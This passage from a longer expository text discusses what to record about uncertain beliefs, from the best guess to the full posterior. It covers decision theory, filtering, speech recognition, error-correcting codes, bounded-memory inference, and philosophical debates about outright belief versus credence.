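In some problems, there is nothing to gain from experimenting. If the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, as in the standard case of certainty equivalence, the controller learns equally fast whatever it does. Let v be the posterior variance of the current state x, and let the next state be gx + u plus noise with variance s². Before the next reading, the variance is V = g²v + s². After a reading with error variance w, it is

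Vw / (V + w)

The action u appears in neither expression because it moves the state by a known amount, which the controller can subtract. The tank's dial is different because its effect is the unknown quantity times u, so a larger turn reveals more about that quantity.

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published a theorem about systems with linear dynamics, quadratic losses and possibly non-linear sensors. It states that certainty equivalence holds for all quadratic losses if and only if past actions have no effect on the posterior variance. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (2022), Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of one direction and gave a counterexample, which shows that certainty equivalence can hold even when actions affect the posterior variance.

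In the counterexample, the state starts with a mean of zero, and the controller sees nothing before its first action. Before its second and last action, a sensor reports only whether the state is above or below zero. The first action therefore affects how much the controller learns. If that action is zero, the next state is equally likely to be on either side, and the sensor's report reduces the variance to 36% of its previous value. If the action shifts the state by one standard deviation, the report is easier to predict, and the variance falls only to 56% on average. Zero is also the best action for steering, because the mean is already on target, so the controller has no reason to depart from the plug-in decision, even though doing so could affect what it learns.

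Derpich and Yüksel then give a weaker condition that is still enough for certainty equivalence. In practice, someone who wants to store only a mean needs to know whether a different action now would give better evidence later. It would for the unmarked dial but not in the counterexample.

### When better evidence makes the decision worse

The value of information can be negative for someone who follows a fixed rule instead of taking the Bayes act after every result. Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 0.4 and its rival, K, has 0.6. The loss is 10 for acting on H when K is true, 1 for acting on K when H is true, and 0 for acting on the true hypothesis. Someone who always acts on the most probable hypothesis will act on K, with an expected loss of 0.4.

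A test is now available that gives a positive result in 75% of cases where H is true and a third of cases where K is true. A positive result raises the probability of H to 0.6, so the person switches to H, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. A negative result lowers it to 0.2, so they stay with K, with an expected loss of 0.2. The two results are equally common, so the average expected loss is 2.1, more than five times what it was without the test.

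The Bayes act is to choose H only if its probability is above 10/11. Someone who follows this rule acts on K after either result, with an average loss of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as without the test. The value of the test is therefore 0 for this person and −1.7 for someone who acts on the most probable hypothesis.

Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses and a fixed rule chooses an action from the posterior. Let r(b) be the rule's expected loss when the posterior is b. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data, in Blackwell's sense, never raise the rule's expected loss if and only if r is concave, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph.

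For the "if" part, suppose one dataset is a garbled version of another. The posterior from the garbled data is then the average of the posteriors that the better data could have produced. If r is concave, the average of its values at those posteriors is never more than its value at their average, so the better data can't have a higher expected loss. For the "only if" part, if r is not concave, there are two posteriors for which the average of the losses is higher than the loss at their average. Iqbal and Rainforth construct an experiment that sometimes produces one of these two posteriors, and a coarser version that merges the two results. The rule does better with the coarser version.

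In the example, if p is the probability of H, the loss of the rule that acts on the most probable hypothesis is

- p when p is below 0.5
- 10(1 − p) when p is above 0.5.

This jumps from 0.5 to 5 as p passes 0.5, and a concave function can't have a jump there. If both mistakes carry the same loss, the jump disappears, r is concave, and better data never raise the expected loss. The expected loss of the Bayes act is always concave, because at each p it is the lowest of several straight lines.

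More evidence can still help the MAP rule when some errors are worse than others. A test that revealed the truth would reduce the rule's expected loss from 0.4 to zero. Evidence does harm when it is strong enough to change the most probable hypothesis but too weak to justify the change in action. Someone using the MAP rule who kept the full posterior could see that such a test would do harm and decline it or, better, change the rule, but someone who treated K as certain would expect the test to make no difference.

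Sometimes the person collecting the evidence can't change the rule because somebody else will apply it. Iqbal and Rainforth show that uncertainty about who that will be can remove the danger. Suppose each possible user acts on H when its probability is above some threshold, and the thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The average loss is then

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 11p(1 − p)

which is concave, although hardly any of the users has a concave loss alone. The test from the example lowers the average loss from 2.64 to 2.20. This assumes that the thresholds are unrelated to which hypothesis is true. It also says nothing in favour of the users' rules, since the Bayes act would lose only 0.4.

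Another person's rule can also make evidence valuable to someone who wouldn't need it for their own decision. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a drug trial's sponsor has a fairly favourable prior about a therapy. Under that prior, approving it for everyone would be worth 87.5 million euros on average, and knowing its exact effects would add only 30 million. Even the smallest single-stage trial would cost 17 million and leave much of the uncertainty. If the regulator took the Bayes act on the same beliefs, the sponsor's best single-stage option would be to run no trial. But the regulator approves a therapy only if it passes a fixed statistical test, so without a trial the sponsor gets nothing. A two-stage trial designed for that test is worth about 58 million euros.

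In another simulation, a manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections of a batch of goods before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects 4 of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only if the probability that the batch is good is at least 80%. A manufacturer who inspects to settle their own opinion makes only 15% of the first five inspections in the suspect zones and often stops early. The consumer then accepts fewer than 1% of the batches, and the manufacturer's average loss is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.52 from inspecting at random until the limit. A manufacturer who plans for the consumer's rule makes 96% of the first five inspections in the suspect zones, inspects for longer, and has an average loss of 0.27.

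## What can be kept between the best guess and the full posterior?

The full posterior for the first pump takes only two numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two. Storage becomes a problem when a record covers many related variables. If each of n parts can be sound or worn, the joint posterior covers 2ⁿ combinations and takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for ten parts, more than a million for twenty, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

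If the parts wore out independently, n numbers would be enough. But Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show that independence can disappear quickly in a system that changes over time. In their example, all the variables start out independent and each affects only a few others. By the third time step they are all correlated, and observations make this happen sooner. A large system therefore needs a record smaller than the full posterior, and many options lie between that and the best guess.

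### The best guess with its probability

The technician could write "seal, 0.5" instead of "seal". This is enough to decide whether to take any simple bet on the seal, whatever the stakes. It also shows that the first pump's diagnosis is much less certain than the second's, which would be "seal, 0.98". If there were only two possible causes, this entry would be the full posterior.

With three causes, the entry "Seal, 0.5" doesn't show how the other 0.5 divides between the bearing and the valve. If the mechanic opens the pump and finds the seal intact, the entry gives no reason to check one before the other, although in the full posterior the bearing is more probable than the valve by 3 to 2. The entry also isn't enough to choose the first repair, because with the repair costs given earlier, replacing the seal is best if the bearing's probability is below about 0.11, and replacing the bearing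 is best if it is higher.

The missing split also affects updating. The vibration recording had a probability of 0.6 given a worn bearing and 0.2 given either of the other faults. If the remaining 0.5 is all on the bearing, the recording lowers the seal's probability to 0.25. If it is all on the valve, the seal stays at 0.5. The correct answer is 0.31. For the second pump, the range is only 0.94 to 0.98, so the split hardly matters.

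### The top few hypotheses

Suppose the plant's list has twelve possible causes, and the posterior is 0.5 for the seal, 0.3 for the bearing and 0.02 for each of ten rarer causes. The technician writes "seal 0.5, bearing 0.3, other 0.2". A later test result is 100 times as probable with a cracked casing, one of the rarer causes, as with any other cause. An engineer who assumes that the 0.2 is evenly divided among the ten will raise "other" to 0.73, which is a good reason to go back to the full list. If the technician had left out the remainder and written "seal 0.625, bearing 0.375", the same result would leave both numbers unchanged, because it is equally probable under either cause.

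A short list works badly when the uncertainty comes from many small choices. For example, suppose a form has ten independent fields with two options each. If the better option has a probability of 0.9 in every field, the eleven most probable ways to fill in the form have a total probability of 0.74. If the better option has a probability of only 0.6, that total falls below 0.05.

The length of the list can depend on the posterior. One rule is to keep every hypothesis that is at least a quarter as probable as the best one. With the original three causes, this rule keeps all three for the first pump and only the seal for the second.

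### Rival interpretations of speech

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II in the 1970s to turn spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts into database queries. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* how separate programs wrote hypotheses about syllables, words and phrases on a shared "blackboard", each with a rating from 0 to 100. If a listener can't tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", there are four possible phrases to consider. Hearsay-II could keep such competing hypotheses until grammar or further evidence distinguished between them, and when their ratings were close, it usually extended several before choosing.

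Keeping only the top-rated word at each point would have worked badly, because the correct word ranked about 4.5 on average, with about 20 incorrect words competing for the same stretch of sound. The first pass also missed about a quarter of the spoken words altogether, so another program had to suggest words that fit the grammar.

Hearsay-II's ratings weren't probabilities, and it combined them by improvised rules. The designers of another system, HWIM, used test data to calibrate its scores so that they could combine them with Bayes' theorem. Without such calibration, a rating of 80 may show which hypothesis is ahead but not how probable it is.

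A third system, HARPY, worked through each sentence from left to right. At every step it kept all the partial interpretations whose scores were within a fixed margin of the best, a method called beam search, so it kept many when the sound was ambiguous and few when one interpretation was clearly ahead. HARPY misunderstood 5% of the test sentences and Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of the same sentences, and HARPY needed about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues think HARPY did better partly because it was less likely to discard the right interpretation early. But it also had better rules for how words run together, and its designers had spent more time tuning it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping more hypotheses.

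### Tracking and language pipelines

After two aircraft cross paths on a radar screen, either blip could be either aircraft. Donald Reid published a method in 1979, now called multiple-hypothesis tracking, that keeps both assignments with their probabilities. If one blip later makes a turn that only one of the aircraft could make, the tracker can correct the whole history. Each ambiguous crossing can double the number of assignments, so ten crossings could produce 1,024. Trackers therefore drop improbable assignments and merge similar ones, and they can't recover the ones they drop.

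Language-processing programs often worked in stages. One stage labelled the parts of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and a third identified who did what to whom. Each usually passed on only its best guess, so an early mistake could cause errors in every later stage. In 2006, Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng treated such a pipeline as a network of uncertain variables. They sampled possible analyses at each stage, passed the samples on, and looked for the most probable final output. This improved results in identifying who did what to whom and in judging whether one text implies another.

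Another option is to pass on a ranked list of analyses. The list is easier to produce if a program already ranks its answers, but the top entries may all be minor variations of one another, as in the ten-field form. Samples are more likely to include analyses that differ in several places. A later method gave the next program the probabilities themselves, as weights on the features it used. Many current systems avoid the problem by training a single neural network to produce the answer directly from the text.

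### A set of samples

Each sample is one complete hypothesis, and a hypothesis's share of the samples represents its probability. For the first pump, 100 samples might include 50 for the seal, 30 for the bearing and 20 for the valve. To update the probabilities, the engineer weights each sample by the probability of the vibration recording under that cause. The weights for the three causes total 10, 18 and 4, which give the correct probabilities of 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13. A particle filter does the same and then draws a new set of samples in proportion to the weights. If the system changes over time, the filter also moves each sample to a new state, chosen at random according to the model.

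Samples preserve the dependence between variables. On the form with parts and suppliers, every sample is a whole form, so the impossible combination (b, 1) never appears. The manager can also use samples to answer questions that nobody thought of in advance, such as how much downtime to expect. To estimate it, the manager looks up the repair time for each sample and takes the average.

The main weakness of keeping samples is that they can miss rare hypotheses. The bearing has a probability of 0.01 for the second pump, so there is a 37% chance that 100 random samples don't include it. If they don't, later evidence can't bring it back unless someone adds new samples. Estimates for common hypotheses have smaller relative errors. If the true probability is 0.3, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.05.

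### Means, counts and likelihood ratios

For a Gaussian posterior, the mean and variance are a complete record. Suppose the mean is m and the variance is v, and a new reading y has an error variance of w. The new mean is

(wm + vy) / (v + w)

and the new variance is vw / (v + w). If an operator's estimate of a tank's level is 50 cm with a variance of 4, a reading of 53 cm with a variance of 1 moves the estimate to 52.4 cm. If the original variance were only 0.25, the same reading would move it to 50.6 cm. An operator who had kept only the mean wouldn't know which was right.

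The Kalman filter repeats this calculation for systems that change over time, and it stays exact if the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. For twenty variables, it stores 20 means and 210 variances and covariances.

The mean and variance can mislead when the posterior is not shaped like a Gaussian. The first pump's repair time has a mean of 4.8 hours and a variance of 12.16. A Gaussian with those values gives an 18% chance of a repair longer than 8 hours, when the true figure is 30%, and an 8% chance of a negative repair time. A mixture of several Gaussians could describe separate peaks, but Boyen and Koller point out that the number of components usually grows exponentially over time unless someone limits it.

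Some other models also have short, exact summaries. A prior is called conjugate to a model if the posterior always has the same mathematical form as the prior. With a flat prior, one failure in four tests gave the new pump model a Beta(2, 4) posterior for its failure probability. Each further failure adds 1 to the first number, and each success adds 1 to the second. These two numbers are enough to answer any question about that probability, as long as it is the same for every test. We can't tell from them whether all the failures came from one batch or whether the pumps are getting worse.

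A technician can also record the effect of the evidence separately from the prior, as a log-likelihood ratio. For seal against bearing, the slow fall in pressure has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, and the vibration recording has one of ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. The two readings are independent once the fault is known, so the technician can update by adding their ratios. The total is −0.59, so the evidence multiplies the odds of seal to bearing by about 0.56. With three causes, the technician needs a second total, for seal against valve.

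Someone with a different prior can also use this record. If bearings fail three times as often as seals at another plant, an engineer there can start from odds of 1 to 3 and add the same evidence. With only the posterior, the engineer would first need to find out the technician's prior. Two technicians who used different evidence can also add their totals without counting the prior twice. As with a stored posterior, adding a new cause later requires the original data.

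### Soft and hard decisions

Radio engineers have measured how much is lost when a receiver passes on only its best guess. A transmitter sends each bit as a signal of +1 or −1, and noise changes the value on the way. A receiver that makes "hard decisions" passes only the sign of each value to the decoder, the program that corrects errors, while one that makes "soft decisions" passes the measured value.

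Suppose the transmitter sends the same bit three times, and the receiver measures −0.1, −0.2 and 1.5. With hard decisions, the vote is two to one for −1. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, each measurement's log-likelihood ratio for +1 over −1 is twice the measured value. The first two measurements are only weak evidence for −1, with ratios of −0.2 and −0.4, while the third has a ratio of 3. The three ratios add up to 2.4, which favours +1 by about 11 to 1.

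*Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) gives another example, in which the transmitter adds one bit to each message to make the number of 1s even. If the number of 1s received is odd, a decoder using hard decisions can detect the error but not locate it. With soft decisions, the decoder flips the bit whose measured value was closest to zero, since it is the most likely to be wrong.

Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, put the usual loss from hard decisions at 2 to 3 decibels, which means a transmitter needs about 1.6 to 2 times as much power to get the same error rate. For very weak signals, the theoretical loss is close to 2 decibels, because the sign of a weak measurement has only 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the measurement. The receiver then needs about 1.57 times as many measurements.

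Even a rough indication of confidence avoids most of this loss. By 1971, engineers working on satellite links had found that rounding each measurement to one of eight levels loses less than 0.25 decibels compared with using the exact value. Eight levels take three bits per measurement, two more than a hard decision.

The posterior mean can also express this confidence. If a symbol is either +1 or −1, a mean of 0.37 corresponds to a probability of 0.685 for +1. TU Berlin's *MAP and MMSE Estimators* warns students not to report such a mean as the decoded symbol, since no symbol has that value, but notes that it is useful as soft information in later calculations.

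### Keeping the evidence

Someone who keeps the raw pressure log and vibration recording can recalculate the posterior whenever they need it. They can change the prior, add a cracked casing to the list of causes or correct a mistake in the likelihoods. They can also check whether a colleague has already used the same recording. But the archive grows with every observation, and each new question may require a long calculation.

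Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice*, point out that if the same data matter for many decisions, storing the data is more efficient than storing every posterior that might be relevant. They study people who recalculate their beliefs from the past experiences they remember, without realising they have forgotten any.

In the model, the expected number of remembered experiences stops growing, so beliefs keep varying at random no matter how long the person has been learning. Suppose a quarter of the tests of a pump end in failure, and an engineer remembers about 20 tests at random each time they estimate the failure rate. Even after 10,000 tests, the failure rate among the remembered tests will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the engineer had kept a running count of failures and successes, the estimate would have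 settled close to 25%. A random sample of the evidence may therefore be a much worse record than the count, even though the full evidence is a better one.

### Do approximation errors grow or fade?

Someone who tracks a changing system with a simplified posterior has to simplify it again after every update, and each simplification can add error. Boyen and Koller prove that the accumulated error stays within a limit if the system is random enough.

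Their proof measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the approximate one. Take the two starting states whose probabilities for the next state overlap least, and call the overlap γ. Each time the system moves, the error from earlier approximations shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − γ. New observations don't increase the error on average. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected total is never more than

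ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε / γ

For example, a valve might have a 10% chance of switching between open and closed each minute. If it is open now, the probabilities for the next minute are 0.9 for open and 0.1 for closed. If it is closed now, they are reversed. The overlap between these two distributions is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If each approximation adds an error of at most 0.01, the expected total error is at most 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, no matter how long the process runs.

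The first pump's fault doesn't change, so its γ is 0 and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem also doesn't help someone who stores only the best guess as certain, because the divergence is infinite when a record gives zero probability to something still possible. But this mistake is less permanent in a changing system. If an operator records "open" as certain and remembers that the valve can switch, the probability of "open" a minute later is 0.9, and strong evidence for "closed" can still change the operator's mind.

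Boyen and Koller tested their method on a model of motorway traffic with ten related variables. They divided the variables into two groups of five and treated the groups as independent. If all the variables were yes-or-no, describing their distribution this way would take 62 numbers instead of 1,023. Each update was about 15 times as fast as the exact calculation. Over 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007 and showed no sign of growing, though it briefly reached 0.065.

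The choice of groups made a large difference. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| How they grouped the ten variables | Average error | Speed compared with the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five, following the structure of the system | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| Four smaller groups, made by dividing those two | 0.015 | 20 times |
| Three groups, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 20 times |

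Neighbouring groups can also share variables. In a model of a water purification plant, this reduced the average error from 0.006 with three separate groups to 0.0015, but the speed-up fell from 31-fold to 13-fold.

The theoretical limit on the error was far too loose for these systems. For the two groups of five, the guaranteed mixing rate was 0.00000004, which would allow the total error to reach 25 million times the error of one approximation. The theory correctly predicted that the groups that ignored the structure would do worst, but the evidence that the method works in practice comes from the tests. The limit also applies only to the error averaged over possible observations, so an unusual series of readings can still cause a large temporary error.

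### Making the best use of a few memory states

Even with two hypotheses, an exact posterior can need unlimited memory. Suppose H and K are equally probable at the start, and each observation points to the true one with probability ρ. As in the tiger problem, the posterior depends only on the difference between the number of observations favoring H and the number favoring K, which can grow without limit. A reasoner with N memory states has to stop counting at some maximum difference.

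In 1970, Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the best possible accuracy for such a reasoner over a long series of observations. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls their solution a "saturable counter". The states form a row, with K at one end and H at the other. An observation for H moves the counter one step towards H, and an observation for K moves it one step towards K. At either end, more evidence for the same side changes nothing, and evidence for the other side moves the counter back only with a small probability. As that probability approaches zero, the long-run chance of being right approaches

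1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ) / ρ)ᴺ⁻¹)

The table compares this limit with two simpler counters that start in the middle, when each observation is right 60% of the time.

| Memory states | Never leaves an end state | Always responds to contrary evidence | Rarely leaves an end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a 2023 survey, explains that the random rule keeps the counter in the end states most of the time, where it is least likely to be wrong. A counter that never leaves an end state can't revise an answer based on early evidence, while one that always responds to contrary evidence spends too much time near the middle.

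Having a few states between "H" and "K" also lets weak evidence accumulate, so several weak observations in a row can change the answer, which they never could for the earlier reasoner who stored only the best guess.

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that this way of using a small memory could explain some familiar biases. Suppose two people have four memory states each. One starts in state 2, leaning towards K, and the other in state 3, leaning towards H. Both then see one observation for K followed by two for H. The first person moves to state 1 and will probably stay there, ignoring the evidence for H. The second moves down to state 2 and then up to state 4. After the same evidence, each is more convinced of what they believed at the start. With full posteriors, both would have moved slightly towards H.

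Wilson also shows that when observations vary in strength and the series is likely to be very long, the best rule ignores all but the strongest kind of evidence for each side. A reasoner who may have to decide soon can't count on such evidence arriving in time. The model therefore shows that a sensible use of limited memory can produce these biases, but not that it does so in people, who rarely face a single yes-or-no question for thousands of observations.

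The best rule also changes when the evidence comes from an opponent. In *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games*, Monte (2014) considers a player who wants to know whether an opponent always makes the same move or is only pretending to. One different move proves the opponent is pretending, so the player can go straight to the end state for that conclusion and stay there. The player instead randomizes in the middle states, sometimes not updating after seeing the expected move. Monte interprets this as a test of the opponent, who would otherwise need only a few such moves to build a false reputation.

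## Can outright beliefs do the work of probabilities?

People often say that the shop is open or that the train leaves at six without saying how confident they are. Philosophers call it outright belief when a person treats something as true in reasoning and attaches no probability to it. Outright beliefs are easier to maintain than credences, or degrees of confidence, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether outright beliefs can replace credences or only supplement them.

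### Should scientists accept hypotheses?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid judging how much a mistake would matter. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

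In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that the stakes matter and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. In his example, a doctor wants a batch of polio vaccine for children, and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. Suppose a laboratory finds a 0.99 probability that the batch is free of active virus. (The figures are invented.) If a bad dose would do a child 1,000 times as much harm as a good dose would do good, the doctor should use the batch only if this probability is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If the harm to a monkey would be only 20 times the benefit, the vet needs a probability above 20/21, or about 0.95.

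The vet should therefore use the batch, and the doctor shouldn't. Announcing that the vaccine is safe would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would leave the monkeys unvaccinated. Applying the strictest standard to everything would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Reporting the probability, 0.99, lets both decide correctly. Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for laws of nature, because people use them in so many different decisions.

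Jeffrey also denied that people must treat a hypothesis as certain to act on it. A skater will either fall through the ice or not, but can weigh an afternoon's skating against the risk of a soaking and decide to skate without being sure that the ice will hold. It can even make sense to act on a very improbable hypothesis, as in Bishop's X-ray example.

Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He objected that a scientist who reports 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Rudner seems right that somebody has to decide when a number is good enough to publish. But a slightly wrong number usually does less damage than a wrong verdict. If a fuller analysis of the vaccine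 would have given 0.98, the doctor and the vet would still make the same choices. The error matters only to someone whose threshold is between 0.98 and 0.99, and that person loses at most 1% of the total at stake.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal has other difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and it doesn't look much like science as we know it. Books on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

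### What do outright beliefs add to credences?

In 1970, Jeffrey asked the same question about belief in general. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had analysed belief as a matter of degree. Jeffrey suspected that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" and invited anyone who disagreed to show him what was left. Philosophers now call this the Bayesian challenge, which is to explain why people who have credences would need outright beliefs as well.

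A popular answer is that outright beliefs save effort. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely rain is during a tennis match but can't remember where the match will be.

| City | Credence that the match is there | Probability of rain there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.336 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
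| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.772. Someone who believes outright that the match is in New York or Boston, and thinks the two equally likely, can just average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is off by only 0.028.

This outright belief keeps more information than a best guess would, because it rules out only the improbable city and leaves the choice between New York and Boston open. Those two are tied, and picking either would give a probability of rain of 0.7 or 0.9, which is much further from the right answer. Everyday reasoning often mixes beliefs and credences in this way. In Staffel's example, someone thinks that Janet will cook either Indian or Chinese food and that it probably won't be Indian because they had that last time, and concludes that it will probably be Chinese.

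Ignoring Los Angeles could still be a mistake in another decision. Suppose that paying $10 now to hold a cheap seat on a flight to Los Angeles would save $500 if the match is there. The expected saving is 0.04 × $500 = $20, so the seat is worth holding, but someone who has ruled out Los Angeles sees no reason to pay. Staffel accepts that beliefs are a poor guide when an error is unlikely but could have serious consequences, as in deciding whether to buy travel insurance. People seem to notice this and often go back to their credences when the stakes rise. Many philosophers therefore treat an outright belief as a credence of 1 that holds only in a particular context.

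### The cost of keeping beliefs in order

Someone who rules out Los Angeles also has to decide what to do with their other credences. John Harsanyi (1985) and Roger Clarke (2013) proposed that people adjust them as if they had learned the match was somewhere else. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because the person follows the rule for updating on new evidence without having any.

In the tennis example, this only means dividing 0.48 by 0.96 to get 0.5. But the location may also affect the person's credences about the crowd, the players' form and the cost of a hotel, and those would all have to change too. Calculations of this kind are NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Experiments suggest that people only roughly follow the rule for real evidence,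 so they are unlikely to follow it exactly here.

This produces Staffel's puzzle. If the purpose of outright beliefs is to save effort, they can't depend on a procedure that uses up the effort they save. Calling pseudo-conditionalization an ideal people should aim for doesn't help either. Staffel compares this to a university that provides bicycles so students can cross campus faster, then forbids them to ride faster than walking speed.

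Staffel concludes that people must use some less demanding method and accept a little inconsistency. For example, suppose a person's credences are 0.86 for "A and B" and 0.10 for "A without B", so their credence in A is 0.96. They then treat A as true without changing the other two credences. Those two credences still add up to 0.96, but the credence in A is now 1.

Someone could exploit this gap. If the person trades at prices set by their credences, they would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and sell similar tickets on "A and B" for $0.86 and on "A without B" for $0.10. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 4 cents. Staffel argues that the loss is small because the ignored probability was small.

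Skipping the rescaling can even improve the answer. With the original credences for New York and Boston, the probability of rain comes to 0.336 + 0.432 = 0.768, which is closer to the correct 0.772 than the rescaled answer of 0.8. This is because rain is unlikely in Los Angeles. If r is the probability of rain there, the error is 0.04 × |0.8 − r| with rescaling and 0.04 × r without it, so rescaling is better only when r is above 0.4.

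*How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* (Kinney, 2025) proposes a different solution, a form of pseudo-conditionalization that is fast enough to be practical. It relies on outright beliefs about which claims influence the probability of which others, instead of beliefs about single claims. Such beliefs could save work. For example, ten yes-or-no questions normally need 1,023 probabilities, but 19 are enough if a person believes that each answer depends only on the one before it. The saving is safe only if the beliefs about influence are roughly right, as the badly chosen groups in Boyen and Koller's traffic model showed.

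Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, doubts that saving effort is the only purpose of belief. Lara Buchak offers an alternative that connects belief with blame. Suppose that either Barbara or Jake stole your phone, and all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but Buchak argues that you shouldn't believe it or blame him. Staffel replies that we could explain this without outright belief, by saying that blame requires a high credence based on evidence about Jake himself. On either view, a record containing only "Jake" or "Jake, 0.91" would be a bad basis for blame, because it omits what kind of evidence supports it.

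### Do credences simplify reasoning too?

In *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do*, Dinges (2021) rejects the popular answer to Jeffrey's challenge, that beliefs simplify reasoning, because credences simplify it at least as well. On this view, a person with a high credence in something is already disposed to treat it as true, so a separate belief would add nothing. Dinges also argues that belief fits the examples badly. If there is a 96% chance that the match isn't in Los Angeles, people might well ignore Los Angeles when estimating the chance of rain, but few would assert that the match isn't there.

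Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, replies that a disposition to treat something as true can't be what simplifies reasoning. A mathematician who believes that a formula is false may assume that it is true for a proof by contradiction. The assumption simplifies the reasoning, even though the mathematician's belief is a disposition to treat the formula as false. Palmira argues that an attitude simplifies reasoning only if it represents its content as true. Outright belief, assumption and imagination all do so, but a credence of 0.9 leaves open that the claim is false. A person can round that credence up to 1, but then the rounded attitude simplifies the reasoning, rather than the original credence.

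This reply depends on a definition that Dinges needn't accept. Both sides agree that people often reason as if a probable claim were certain, and they disagree partly about which mental state explains this. Neither side gives a reason to discard the original probability, which the person will need if the stakes change.

Ballarini takes a third position, that credences play no part in deliberate reasoning. The argument starts from the finding that people tend to reason from one possibility at a time even when they know there are others, as in the experiments on uncertain categories and causes. Ballarini thinks beliefs about probabilities explain this better than credences do. A person may hold the outright belief that there is a 34% chance of one cause, and then fail to use it.

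### Believing whatever is probable enough

If outright beliefs come from credences, some rule should connect them. The simplest, which philosophers call the Lockean rule after John Locke, is to believe anything whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.

In 1961, Henry Kyburg described a problem for this rule, now known as the lottery paradox. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and exactly one of 100 lottery tickets will win. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so a person who follows the rule believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the person is certain that one will. A higher threshold fails in a larger lottery, one with 1/(1 − t) tickets for a threshold of t.

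One response is to let a person believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". But then they can't safely use several beliefs as premises in one argument, which is much of the reason for having beliefs.

Threshold rules may also be poor guides to action. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, compared four kinds of threshold rule in decisions under time pressure. The rules differed in whether they used a fixed threshold or took the stakes into account, and in whether they tracked every possibility or only a few. The best rule depended on the difficulty of the problem and the stakes. A rule that did well everywhere had to combine several of them, and Huang doubts that such a rule would still be simple enough to save effort.

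### Updating beliefs without the probabilities

Lin and Kelly (2012) found in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that threshold rules have another problem when new evidence arrives. They consider a lottery in which ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have a 1/4 chance each. The threshold for belief is 3/4, and a person also believes whatever follows from their beliefs.

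"Ticket 2 will lose" and "ticket 3 will lose" each have a probability of exactly 3/4, so the person believes both. Together they imply that ticket 1 will win, so the person believes this too, although its probability is only 1/2. Then the organisers withdraw ticket 3. The odds between the other tickets are still 2 to 1, so ticket 1 now has a probability of 2/3. But the probability that ticket 2 will lose has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3, which is below the threshold. The person therefore stops believing that ticket 1 will win, even though the withdrawal made it more likely to win.

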